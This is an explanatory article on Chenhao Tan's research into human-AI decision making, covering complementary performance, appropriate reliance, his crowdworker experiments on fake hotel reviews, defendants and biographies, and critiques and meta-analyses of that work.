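# Chenhao Tan on appropriate reliance and human-AI complementarity

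## What Tan means by complementary performance and appropriate reliance

Human-AI decision making is a field of computer science that studies how people make decisions when a machine-learning model advises them. Typically, the model predicts an outcome, such as whether a defendant will break the terms of bail or whether a scan shows a tumour, and a person sees the prediction and makes the final decision. Researchers call the person and the model together a human-AI team. They hope for complementary performance, which means that the person with AI assistance does better than either the person or the AI alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means that the person follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

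Chenhao Tan, an associate professor of computer science and data science at the University of Chicago, has studied these questions since at least 2019. His experiments with co-authors mostly found that human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone. He came to the subject from research on language and persuasion. In 2016 he and colleagues examined which arguments changed people's minds on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it.

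### From emulating people to empowering them

In the abstract of a talk at the University of Illinois, Tan calls for a shift from emulating people to empowering them. He compares the human to a puzzle piece whose shape engineers have to know before they can build an AI that complements it. He used the same words for *Human-centered AI* (2024), a talk in Chicago. On this view, researchers have to do more than make models more accurate. They also have to find out where people go wrong and how people interpret explanations, meaning information that conveys the basis of a prediction, such as highlighted words or similar past cases. In the Illinois abstract, Tan reports that current explanations fail to improve decisions as hoped, which he attributes to a neglect of how people interpret them.

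He had described the arrangement he wants three years earlier, in the University of Chicago's *New Asst. Prof. Chenhao Tan Explores The Future of Human-Centered AI* (2021). Engineers often use "human in the loop" to mean a person who confirms an AI's decisions or supplies it with training data. Tan would reverse the roles, so that the AI makes suggestions it can explain and people combine them with their own expertise and values. His reason was that one person or a small group often makes legal, medical and policy decisions with very little help, and an effective AI adviser could help all of these decision-makers at once.

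Whether an AI adviser "works" depends on what the human-AI team is compared with. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone succeeds only when the standard is the person's unaided performance. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey Tan wrote with Vivian Lai, Chacha Chen, Q. Vera Liao and Alison Smith-Renner, called for common frameworks so that studies could build on one another. Tan's own papers supply some of the vocabulary.

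### Discovering tasks and emulating tasks

The most important distinction in that vocabulary is where the right answer comes from. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) contrasts naming the object in a picture with deciding on bail. Human performance is the upper limit in naming objects, and engineers train the model to imitate it. Deciding on bail is hard for both people and machines, and a model with enough data may find patterns that people have missed or would find counterintuitive.

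Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, took the names for the two kinds of task, emulating and discovering, from a 2020 paper by Lai and others. In an emulating task, human judgement defines the right answer. In a discovering task, facts outside human judgement determine it, such as whether a defendant reoffends or a tumour is present. Complementary performance has a clear meaning only in discovering tasks. If people define the truth, they score 100% by definition and no team can do better. A single person can still fall short of that, because the official label usually reflects the majority of several annotators. But AI assistance then only brings that person's answers closer to the majority's, and Liu and colleagues regard this as data annotation, different in kind from deciding about a defendant.

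Some tasks fall between the two. A product review's author, not its reader, determines whether it was meant as praise, yet most readers can tell at a glance. Liu and colleagues place this task, sentiment analysis, nearer the emulating end, and add that non-native speakers may find it harder than native speakers do. Its classification matters because it affects how to interpret a well-known exception to the usual results. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that human-AI teams beat the AI alone at judging the sentiment of beer and Amazon reviews and at answering questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Classing sentiment analysis as emulation somewhat weakens the review result as an exception, but does less to weaken the LSAT result. Bansal and colleagues attributed the LSAT result to the people and the AI being about equally accurate to begin with. Liu and colleagues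 replied that nobody had defined how small a gap counts as "about equal", or shown that a small gap is enough for teams to beat the AI.

Tan's goal of complementary performance is best defined for discovering tasks, but it is also hardest to reach there. Liu and colleagues summarise earlier studies of these tasks as finding that the person alone does worst, the human-AI team does better, and the AI alone does best. The AI's lead often comes from patterns that people cannot easily absorb or use.

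### Why a person keeps the final decision

Lai and Tan give legal and ethical reasons for letting people overrule an AI even when the AI alone does best. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, should not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that judges must know the limitations of such tools. Trial judges likewise decide whether to admit lie-detector evidence. On "fake news", Lai and Tan hold that a government should not have the authority to block information automatically. They therefore treat human agency as a goal alongside accuracy, and set out a spectrum from full human agency to full automation. Their ideal is for the model to improve a person's performance while giving as little information as possible.

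None of these reasons depends on the person being more accurate than the machine. A court that is required to leave sentencing to a judge must do so even if the software would make fewer errors. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they compare teams with the AI alone without recommending that AI replace anyone. The comparison is still useful because it measures how much the person improves or reduces accuracy by overruling the AI.

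As language models have grown stronger, Tan has put more weight on accountability and turned to settings where AI does far more than advise. His essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025) is about research in which AI generates hypotheses, plans experiments and writes code. People remain selectors, who decide which ideas deserve limited money and attention, and evaluators, who check the novelty of hypotheses, the design of experiments and the correctness of code. Tan argues that choosing what to study expresses human values, and that even an AI that chose well could not be held accountable for the choice. He also argues that because attention is scarce, scientists might never find the real breakthroughs if AI systems wrote millions of papers.

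He repeated the forecast about selectors and evaluators in March 2026, in a talk at the University of Notre Dame called *Science in the Age of AI*. The Chicago Human+AI Lab, which he directs, still says its goal is to build "the best AI for humans", though its current interests are scientific discovery and the science of language models. It now also offers its own AI scientist.

The goal has stayed the same, but the division of labour between people and AI has changed a good deal. Tan's argument for a human selector can hold however accurate AI becomes, because it rests on whose values count and who takes responsibility. His argument for a human evaluator is less secure, because checking AI-written code is again a decision to accept or overrule the AI, and a person who is bad at overruling predictions may be bad at this too. Tan's Notre Dame talk also covered work that uses AI to help evaluate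 research, so he is already giving AI part of the evaluator's job.

### The four outcomes and the overruling rule

Liu and colleagues sort every decision by whether the AI's prediction was correct and whether the person agreed with it. Each letter in the table stands for a share of all cases.

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | appropriate agreement (*a*) | over-reliance (*b*) |
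| Person overrules | under-reliance (*c*) | appropriate overruling (*d*) |

They call over-reliance "overtrust", under-reliance "undertrust", and the sum *a* + *d* "appropriate trust". In a task with only two possible answers, this sum equals the team's accuracy, because a person who rejects a wrong "yes" gives the correct "no".

A simple rule follows. The AI's accuracy is *a* + *c*, the share of cases in which it was correct whatever the person did. Subtract that from the team's accuracy:

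(*a* + *d*) − (*a* + *c*) = *d* − *c*

The team's accuracy minus the AI's equals the share of cases in which the person correctly overrules the AI minus the share in which they wrongly overrule it. Cases in which the person agrees with the AI don't affect the difference. The team therefore beats the AI only if the person is right in more than half of the overrulings, however many there are.

In an invented example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two people, Ann and Ben, each see its predictions.

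| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrulings | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong overrulings | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 8 | 17 |
| Final score | 82 | 79 |

Ann overrules the AI 22 times and is right in 12, so she finishes two cases ahead of it. Ben overrules it seven times and is right in three, so he finishes one behind. Ann has achieved complementary performance only if her score without assistance is also below 82.

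Being right in more than half of the cases where one overrules the AI is harder than it sounds. The AI in the example errs in 20% of cases, so someone who overruled it at random would be right only 20% of the time. To break even, a person has to pick out cases where the AI errs two and a half times as often as usual. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it has to err ten times as often as usual in those cases. The requirement is easier to meet where the AI does badly, which is one way to understand why Liu and colleagues wanted to test people on out-of-distribution cases, meaning kinds of cases missing from the AI's training data. In tasks with more than two answers the requirement is stricter, since a person can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

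### Objections to the concepts

Ben's result exposes a problem with the terms. He made 21 errors, 17 of them by following wrong predictions. By the usual definition his main fault is over-reliance, which suggests he should follow the AI less. Yet he would have scored 80 by following it every time. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this contradiction in the published literature. Teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, but a count of their errors suggests that they rely on it too much.

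Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which doesn't separate the ability to judge how likely the AI is to be right in a given case from the ability to decide well based on that judgement. The definition also treats every case of following wrong AI advice the same, whether the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely.

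In their alternative, the person answers before seeing the AI's answer. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two answers differ. Guo and colleagues imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff in each case. The appropriate reliance level is how often this decision-maker sides with the AI. A person over-relies if they side with the AI more often than that and under-relies if they do so less often.

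The shortfall from the ideal score then splits into two parts. Reliance loss is the part that would remain if the person sided with the AI just as often, but in the best possible cases. Discrimination loss is the rest, and comes from siding with the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose that a person and an AI disagree on 30 yes-or-no cases, that the AI is right in 20 of them, and that the available information is enough to tell which. The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI in those 20 cases and gets all 30 right. A real person also sides with the AI 20 times, but it is right in only 15 of those cases, so the person gets 20 of the 30 right. Because the person relies on the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, the whole loss of ten cases is discrimination loss, and telling the person to trust the AI more or less would not fix the problem.

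Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the LSAT experiment of Bansal and colleagues and found that participants relied on the AI too much, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from participants failing to distinguish the AI's good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews and judged it "poorly suited for studying complementary performance", because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only marginally from consulting them.

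Liu and colleagues had already granted part of this in 2021. They noted that the AI beat people working alone in the tasks researchers usually chose, and they blamed the standard design, in which test cases resemble the training data, for leaving people little to contribute. In Tan's defense, the 2019 experiment set out to improve on unaided people while preserving their agency, which is a more modest aim than beating the AI. The overruling rule also still holds, since *d* − *c* is arithmetic and doesn't depend on what the four outcomes are called. But "most errors were followed errors" does not imply "people should follow the AI less", because over-reliance, as Tan's papers measure it, counts one kind of error without identifying the cause.

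Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, question the goal of complementary performance and complain that it has little theory behind it. Researchers can establish it only once the true answers are known, so it doesn't help a doctor while they are seeing a patient. It is also purely relative, so an unskilled person and a bad model achieve it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. A good average can hide worse results for some groups of people, and the measure ignores how large the gain is and how much effort it takes. They add that complementary performance is seldom seen in practice, citing a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. In those studies, teams often beat people alone but did not on average beat the better of the person and the AI. Compared with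 the better of the two, teams did clearly worse on prediction tasks and better on creative work.

They would keep the concept but give it a smaller role. Their framework, computational reliabilism, holds that someone is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if that process is reliable for the task. A record of complementary performance is one piece of evidence that a patient or a regulator can trust what a particular team produces, alongside evidence about scientific standards, training and monitoring. Complementary performance is not necessary for reliability. If an AI never errs, no team can outperform it, but a person who always defers to it is still part of a perfectly reliable process. Nor is it sufficient, because an unskilled person and a bad model can do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable.

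The objection about a perfect AI has little force against Tan, because his papers concern hard tasks in which people and machines both err. To the objection about timing, one can reply for him that complementary performance is meant for comparing designs across many past cases, and that ordinary accuracy has the same limitation. Lai and Tan also weighed accuracy against human agency rather than treating it as the only standard. The objection about the time people spend is harder to answer. Ann had to read 100 cases to get two more answers right. If the law requires a human decision, she would have read them anyway, so the gain takes no extra time. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether two more correct answers are worth the time she spends reading, and the definition of complementary performance gives no way to decide.

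## Experiments with crowdworkers on hotel reviews, defendants and biographies

### Genuine and fake hotel reviews

For their 2019 experiment, Lai and Tan used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes that crowdworkers had written for an earlier research team. Their AI was a linear classifier, a simple and now dated model that gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. They trained it on 80% of the reviews, and it labelled 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Then they hired other crowdworkers to judge whether the same 320 were genuine. Each person judged 20 reviews after three practice examples, for five cents a review and a 40% bonus for each correct answer. Each condition had 80 participants, so every review was judged five times per condition.

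| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *The AI alone* | *87%* |

People without help did about as well as random guessing. The highlighting marked the ten words that weighed most in the AI's decision, with darker blue for more weight. Highlighting without the label helped only slightly, and even that gain may have come from the practice examples. One participant had noticed that a fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for those words afterwards.

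Anyone could have scored 87% by copying the AI's label every time. Even in the best condition, people fell 12 points short, which looks like under-reliance. Participants also followed the AI for bad reasons. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, people agreed with the AI on 73.4% of reviews, significantly more often than when they saw the label alone. Real highlighting raised agreement to 78.7%, so the content of the explanation also had some effect.

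Lai and Tan also gave some participants false figures for the AI's accuracy. Participants told that the AI was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, still agreed with it more and scored higher than those given no figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10% and accuracy by about 7%, back to roughly the level of those who saw only the label. They connect this with earlier research in which ordinary people and even doctors struggled to act on percentages.

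In the condition with highlighted words, people followed about 69 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones out of every 100 reviews, and overruled about 18 correct predictions and 3 wrong ones. These numbers are calculated from the published figures. Under-reliance caused nearly twice as many errors as over-reliance. Only about 16% of people's overrulings were right, compared with 13% if they had overruled at random. Lai and Tan write that people can "somewhat" tell correct predictions from wrong ones, because agreement was higher for correct predictions in all five conditions they compared. However, the difference was statistically significant in only two conditions, and the one with highlighted words was not among them.

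Whether the participants were wrong to overrule the AI as often as they did depends on what they knew. Those who saw only the label had no way of knowing that the AI was right 87% of the time, and it isn't irrational to ignore an adviser of unknown quality. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make this criticism of the whole field in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They examined 46 studies, including Lai and Tan's. In 39 of these, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best answer.

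Lai and Tan drew a different lesson, about a tradeoff between performance and human agency. Explanations without a label leave the decision to the person but barely improve it. A label with a stated accuracy of 87% improves it most, but also pushes people hardest towards accepting the AI's answer. They saw the label with highlighted words as a possible compromise, since it produced nearly the same accuracy without a strong claim about the AI. The random highlighting makes this less convincing. Someone swayed by randomly highlighted words has not obviously kept more control over the decision than someone shown a true accuracy figure, which is at least a reason to follow the AI.

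Because the AI was so much more accurate than the participants, anything that raised their agreement with it also tended to raise their accuracy, including a false statement that the AI was no better than chance. Guo and colleagues therefore judged the experiment a poor test of complementary performance. A fairer test needs cases that are hard for the AI.

### Defendants and biographies unlike the training data

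Liu and colleagues traced part of the AI's advantage to the random split between training and test data, which ensures that the patterns a model has learned still hold in the test data. A court using the model may meet defendants unlike any in the training data. The model's accuracy then drops, and a person might see that one of its patterns no longer makes sense.

They tested this on three datasets. The first contained US Department of Justice records of 40,551 defendants, and the task was to predict who would break the terms of their pretrial release. The second covered 7,214 defendants scored by COMPAS, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The third contained about 205,000 online biographies, from which people had to guess whether the subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

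Liu and colleagues created out-of-distribution cases by training the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 in the first dataset and 26 in the second, then testing it on younger defendants as well. For biographies, they trained it on texts of at least 281 characters and added shorter ones to the test. They chose the cut-offs that reduced the AI's performance most. The table compares the AI with people who had no help.

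| | Person, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | Person, out-of-distribution | AI, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

For each dataset they recruited 1,296 crowdworkers, who each judged ten familiar and ten out-of-distribution cases. They split the crowdworkers into six conditions, which differed in the help people had during a short training phase and during the test. Static help showed the AI's label and colored the attributes or words behind it. With interactive help, people could move a slider to make a defendant older or add prior arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

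On familiar cases, people did worse than the AI in every condition of all three tasks. They also did worse on the short biographies. On young defendants, they did about as well as the AI and slightly better in some conditions, but never by a statistically significant margin. Each condition had 2,160 out-of-distribution judgements, so chance could shift the result by roughly two or three points, and the experiment could have missed a small real gain.

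Matching this AI was not much of an achievement, because it scored only 55% and 56% on young defendants, at most about six points better than a coin toss. In the pretrial release task, people also did slightly better than the AI without its help. The gap narrowed largely because the AI got worse, a possibility that Liu and colleagues raise.

They therefore also looked at agreement. In the pretrial release task, people agreed with wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones in all six conditions. In the COMPAS task, this happened in three of the six. However, in three conditions of each task, participants could not see the AI's prediction during the test, so "agreement" there means only that the person and the AI gave the same answer. Two of the three COMPAS results come from such conditions. For biographies, over-reliance was about the same for long and short texts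 in nearly every condition. People overruled fewer correct predictions on short texts, perhaps because they were less sure of their own answers, and this narrowed the gap between them and the AI.

These results support the common view that human-AI teams seldom beat the AI, but only partly support the view that they beat people working alone. For biographies, people who saw the AI's label during the test were usually more accurate than people who did not. For defendants, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the conditions, including the one without any help, and seeing the AI's predictions made people follow more of its errors.

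Interactive explanations neither raised accuracy nor reduced over-reliance compared with static ones. In the task about release before trial, people who had interactive explanations throughout over-relied on the AI the most. Participants in the interactive conditions also took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for the others. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people were more likely to call the AI's help useful when it was interactive. In a pilot study with 15 students, one described the difficulty: "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

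Liu and colleagues worried that the interactive tools had reinforced biases. In an exit survey about which attributes had influenced them most, people who had used the tools named race and sex more often in the COMPAS task, and age and type of offence more often in the task about release before trial. In the release task they named prior convictions less often, although this was one of the three attributes most closely related to the outcome. The evidence is thin because it relies on self-reports. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that race was among the three most predictive attributes in the COMPAS data. People who changed a defendant's race on the screen and watched the prediction change may have learned the model's pattern rather than acted on their own prejudice.

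### The dispute over equal accuracy

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues based their idea about equal accuracy on earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's. In nearly all of them, the AI was much more accurate than people. For example, when people guessed someone's income bracket, they scored 65% alone and 73% with an AI that scored 75%. When they estimated house prices, their average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with help, while the AI's was $200,000. If the AI is that much better, people may have few of its errors to correct.

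Bansal and colleagues therefore selected test questions on which people and the AI had similar accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. On LSAT questions, people scored about 58% alone and the AI 65%, while the team scored about 70%. Teams also did better than either people or the AI alone on Amazon book reviews, but by a smaller margin. Adding explanations did not improve the teams' accuracy. People who saw highlighted words as well as the AI's confidence scored 88% on beer reviews, and explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues agree with Tan on this point.

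Liu and colleagues' data show that equal accuracy is not enough for a human-AI team to beat the AI. On young defendants, people and the AI were within two points of each other in accuracy, closer than on the LSAT, yet no team reliably beat the AI. Bansal and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that "comparable accuracy does not guarantee complementary partners" because the two sides also need to make different mistakes. On book reviews, the AI's errors overlapped more with people's, and the team gained less.

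Later work supports this. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive mathematical conditions for a team to beat both of its members, which depend on whether each can identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which people correct the AI less when it is much stronger than they are. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was right 66% of the time, but participants were more likely to beat both the AI and their own unaided score when the AI's confidence better indicated which of its answers were right.

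Tan's other reply, that task type matters, is less convincing for the LSAT. Liu and colleagues list question answering among emulating tasks, but they describe discovering tasks as ones where people are far from perfect and researchers can't get the right answers by asking crowdworkers. By that description, the LSAT is a discovering task, because crowdworkers who score 58% could not have supplied its answer key. It is also a real case of complementary performance.

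The two experiments differed in other ways that might explain the results. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right, and on the review tasks paid a large bonus to those who clearly beat the AI. Liu and colleagues revealed the right answers during a training phase of five or six cases. They also described each defendant with only seven attributes, which may be too little information for anyone to do well.

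### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by how much individual scores vary, so that results on different scales can be pooled. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

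The average combines opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, teams beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to copy the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help.

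Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The overruling rule offers a more basic reason. On a yes-or-no question, a person who is more accurate than the AI and keeps their own answer will be right in most disagreements, while a less accurate person who does the same will be wrong in most of them. None of this settles the dispute between Bansal and Tan, because labelling birds is close to naming the object in a picture, the standard emulating task, and people tend to outperform the AI on such tasks.

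The experiments in that analysis mostly involved older models, and the loss may have been shrinking. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in their newest data. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

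The general pattern in Tan's experiments has therefore held beyond the linear classifiers he used. But the evidence for it is narrower than the total of 1,955 results suggests, because only 171 came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is a reason for caution about experiments that relied on crowdworkers. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which neither of Tan's experiments had them do.

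People can still add something despite these losses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models did better than either alone, because they made different errors that cancelled out. A rule combines the separate answers in such a group, whereas one person in a human-AI team has to decide whose answer to accept and may get little chance to learn how.

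Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked how often participants were told the right answers in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had about 30 cases and no such feedback, and only 10 of the 74 papers had a condition that included it. Among experiments with explanations, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.31 without feedback, and better by 0.30 with it. The second figure is based on 24 results and is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could also explain the gap.

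## Designs meant to help people judge when to trust AI

### Training people before they decide

Participants in Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment started judging hotel reviews after only three practice examples. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried a proper tutorial on the same task. Their AI had learned, for instance, that the word "Chicago" points to a fake review. People who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Someone who only sees "Chicago" highlighted is unlikely to work out why.

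One tutorial was a list of six guidelines from published research. One guideline was that fake reviews dwell on things outside the hotel, such as husbands and business trips, while genuine ones say more about the layout of the rooms. Another tutorial was a set of ten reviews. Participants guessed whether each was genuine, then saw the right answer, the AI's label and the words it was based on, with green for genuine and red for fake. Lai and colleagues picked the ten reviews at random, with an algorithm that covered as many important words as possible, or with one that repeated important words at least three examples later, because spaced repetition helps people remember.

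In the first experiment, 480 crowdworkers then judged 20 reviews each without any help. Those who had taken a tutorial scored about 60%, compared with 86% for the AI. Participants scored higher with any of the tutorials than with none, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples, so selecting examples carefully did not help.

A second group of 480 people all took a tutorial, then received different amounts of help. Their accuracy rose to about 70% with red and green highlights, even though the AI's label was hidden. Adding the label, the guidelines or a statement of the AI's accuracy made no significant difference. Lai and colleagues count this as a gain in human agency, since people did as well without being told the AI's answer. But the AI was again a linear classifier, so a reader who sees mostly red can often guess its label. Highlights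 in a single color, which don't reveal the label, did not significantly improve accuracy.

They were also encouraged that 26 of the 320 people shown red and green highlights (8%) beat the AI on their 20 reviews. Luck could explain most of these cases. A person who is right 70% of the time would beat an AI that is right 86% of the time on about 7% of 20-review sets if their errors were independent.

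A third experiment, again with 480 people, confirmed that tutorials raise accuracy when people also have highlights. It also compared the simple AI with BERT, a more accurate language model that scored 91% on the task. People did better with highlights from the simple AI.

The AI happened to be right on all ten example reviews in the tutorials, so nobody practised catching its mistakes. In the second experiment, people agreed with correct predictions more often than with wrong ones, but Lai and colleagues concede that the tutorials failed to establish proper trust in the AI.

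### Hypotheses in place of predictions

In a pilot study with graduate students, all 12 who had studied example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake review. Lai and colleagues concluded that tutorials should help people form hypotheses about the reasons. Someone who knows why "Chicago" is suspicious can also tell when it isn't, such as when a real guest reviewing a New York hotel mentions Chicago as a comparison.

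This suggests a different kind of assistance, in which the AI supplies a general hypothesis and the person applies it to the case. In 2020 Lai and colleagues thought it would be hard to generate such hypotheses automatically, and proposed asking people to suggest them and check them against the model. Language models can now write them, as Tan assumes in an essay on AI scientists.

The six guidelines came from research papers, but they are also hypotheses stated in words, so they give a rough idea of what to expect. With them, people reached about 60% accuracy, well below the AI's. People can't over-rely on a prediction they don't see, but they can still rely too much on a hypothesis that is false or doesn't fit the case. The experiment included no false guidelines, so it could not show whether people would reject them.

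### What an explanation can reveal about errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, a paper Tan co-wrote, offer a theory of why explanations so often disappoint. They distinguish three things that a person might understand:

- the task, a function *f* that gives the right answer for each case
- the model, a function *g* that gives the AI's prediction for each case
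- the model's errors, a function *z* that equals 1 where *f* and *g* differ and 0 where they agree

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows the AI's prediction and the value of *z* also knows the right answer.

Researchers usually compute explanations from *g* alone. Such an explanation can help a person guess what the AI will predict, but once the person sees the prediction, the explanation adds nothing about *f* or *z*. This assumes that the prediction is the best the model can make, so that its inner workings hold no further information about the right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that in discovering tasks, such explanations cannot produce complementary performance unless people contribute their own intuitions, meaning any knowledge or hunches about the task.

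Suppose an AI predicts that a 24-year-old with a master's degree earns less than $50,000, and highlights age as the reason. Alice believes that education affects income more than age does. She sees from the highlight that the AI relied on what she considers the less important fact, so she suspects an error. Bob sees the same case, but education and age are labeled "feature A" and "feature B". He has nothing to compare the highlight with, so his best course is to accept the prediction. Alice does better than Bob only if her belief helps her spot the AI's errors. If most 24-year-olds with master's degrees have only just started work and earn little, she has overruled a correct prediction.

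Designers can avoid the limit described by the theorem by adding information that doesn't come from the model. For instance, Chen and colleagues suggest telling people that the AI is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" weighs heavily in its decision. The example reviews in the tutorials also provided such information, since they came with the right answers.

To show the influence of intuition, Chen and colleagues gave 242 crowdworkers eight made-up profiles like the one Alice saw. People who saw the real labels agreed with the AI 54% of the time, while those who saw "feature A" and "feature B" instead agreed 71% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the higher rate over-reliance, which is hard to reconcile with their theory, because a person without intuitions can do no better than follow the AI.

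A second comparison kept the predictions the same and changed only the explanation. It covered the 70 people who believed, like Alice, that income rises with both education and age and that education matters more. They agreed with the AI 91% of the time when it highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age.

This shows the main difficulty with building on people's intuitions. An explanation that fits them makes a prediction more persuasive, but an AI can be wrong for reasons that look sensible. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it could not show how often this misleads people. Chen and colleagues also say the experiment does not directly substantiate their theorems.

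In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, an outside team (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studied how people use their intuitions in practice by asking 26 people to think aloud while guessing occupations from biographies and predicting incomes. Highlighted features increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. When people saw two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the right answer, over-reliance fell and the human-AI teams achieved complementary performance.

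Participants overruled the AI when they already had a strong view of the answer, thought the explanation rested on poor evidence, or recognised a situation in which an AI was likely to fail. Past cases helped with all three. They interfered less with people's own first judgement, helped them form new intuitions, and signalled when a prediction was unreliable. This fits the theory, since the right answers to past cases are information from outside the model.

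However, this evidence comes from only 26 participants, 42% of whom considered themselves experts in machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made everyone more careful. Valerie Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which highlighted features supported appropriate reliance better than examples did.

### Examples that look similar to people

A past case is useful only if the person can see how it resembles the current one. An AI may treat two pictures as similar because of patterns that people don't notice. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), Liu, Tian, Tan and colleagues tried to correct this by teaching an AI what people find similar.

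They showed crowdworkers a reference picture and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like it. They collected 4,000 such judgements on butterflies and moths and 2,000 on chest X-rays. They then trained a model on two goals at once, with equal weight. The first was to classify pictures correctly. For the second, let *d*₁ be the distance, in the model's internal representation, between the reference and the picture people chose, and *d*₂ the distance between the reference and the other picture. The model incurs a penalty of

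max(*d*₁ − *d*₂ + 1, 0)

The penalty disappears once the chosen picture is closer by at least 1.

In the test, people had to classify a new picture shown with one labelled example from each class, such as the nearest butterfly and the nearest moth. They did not see the AI's prediction. Liu and colleagues call this "neutral support". They also tried "persuasive support", which pairs the nearest example from the class the AI predicts with the farthest example from the other class.

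| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral, similarity learned from people | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, similarity learned from people | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| *Ordinary classifier alone* | *97.5%* | *97.3%* |

Examples chosen by the ordinary classifier were no better than random ones on X-rays and much worse on butterflies and moths. Those chosen by learned similarity raised accuracy a great deal. The people reading the X-rays had no medical training, and with neutral support they still scored 18 points below the classifier. The experiment had no group without examples, so it doesn't show how much people gained over working alone.

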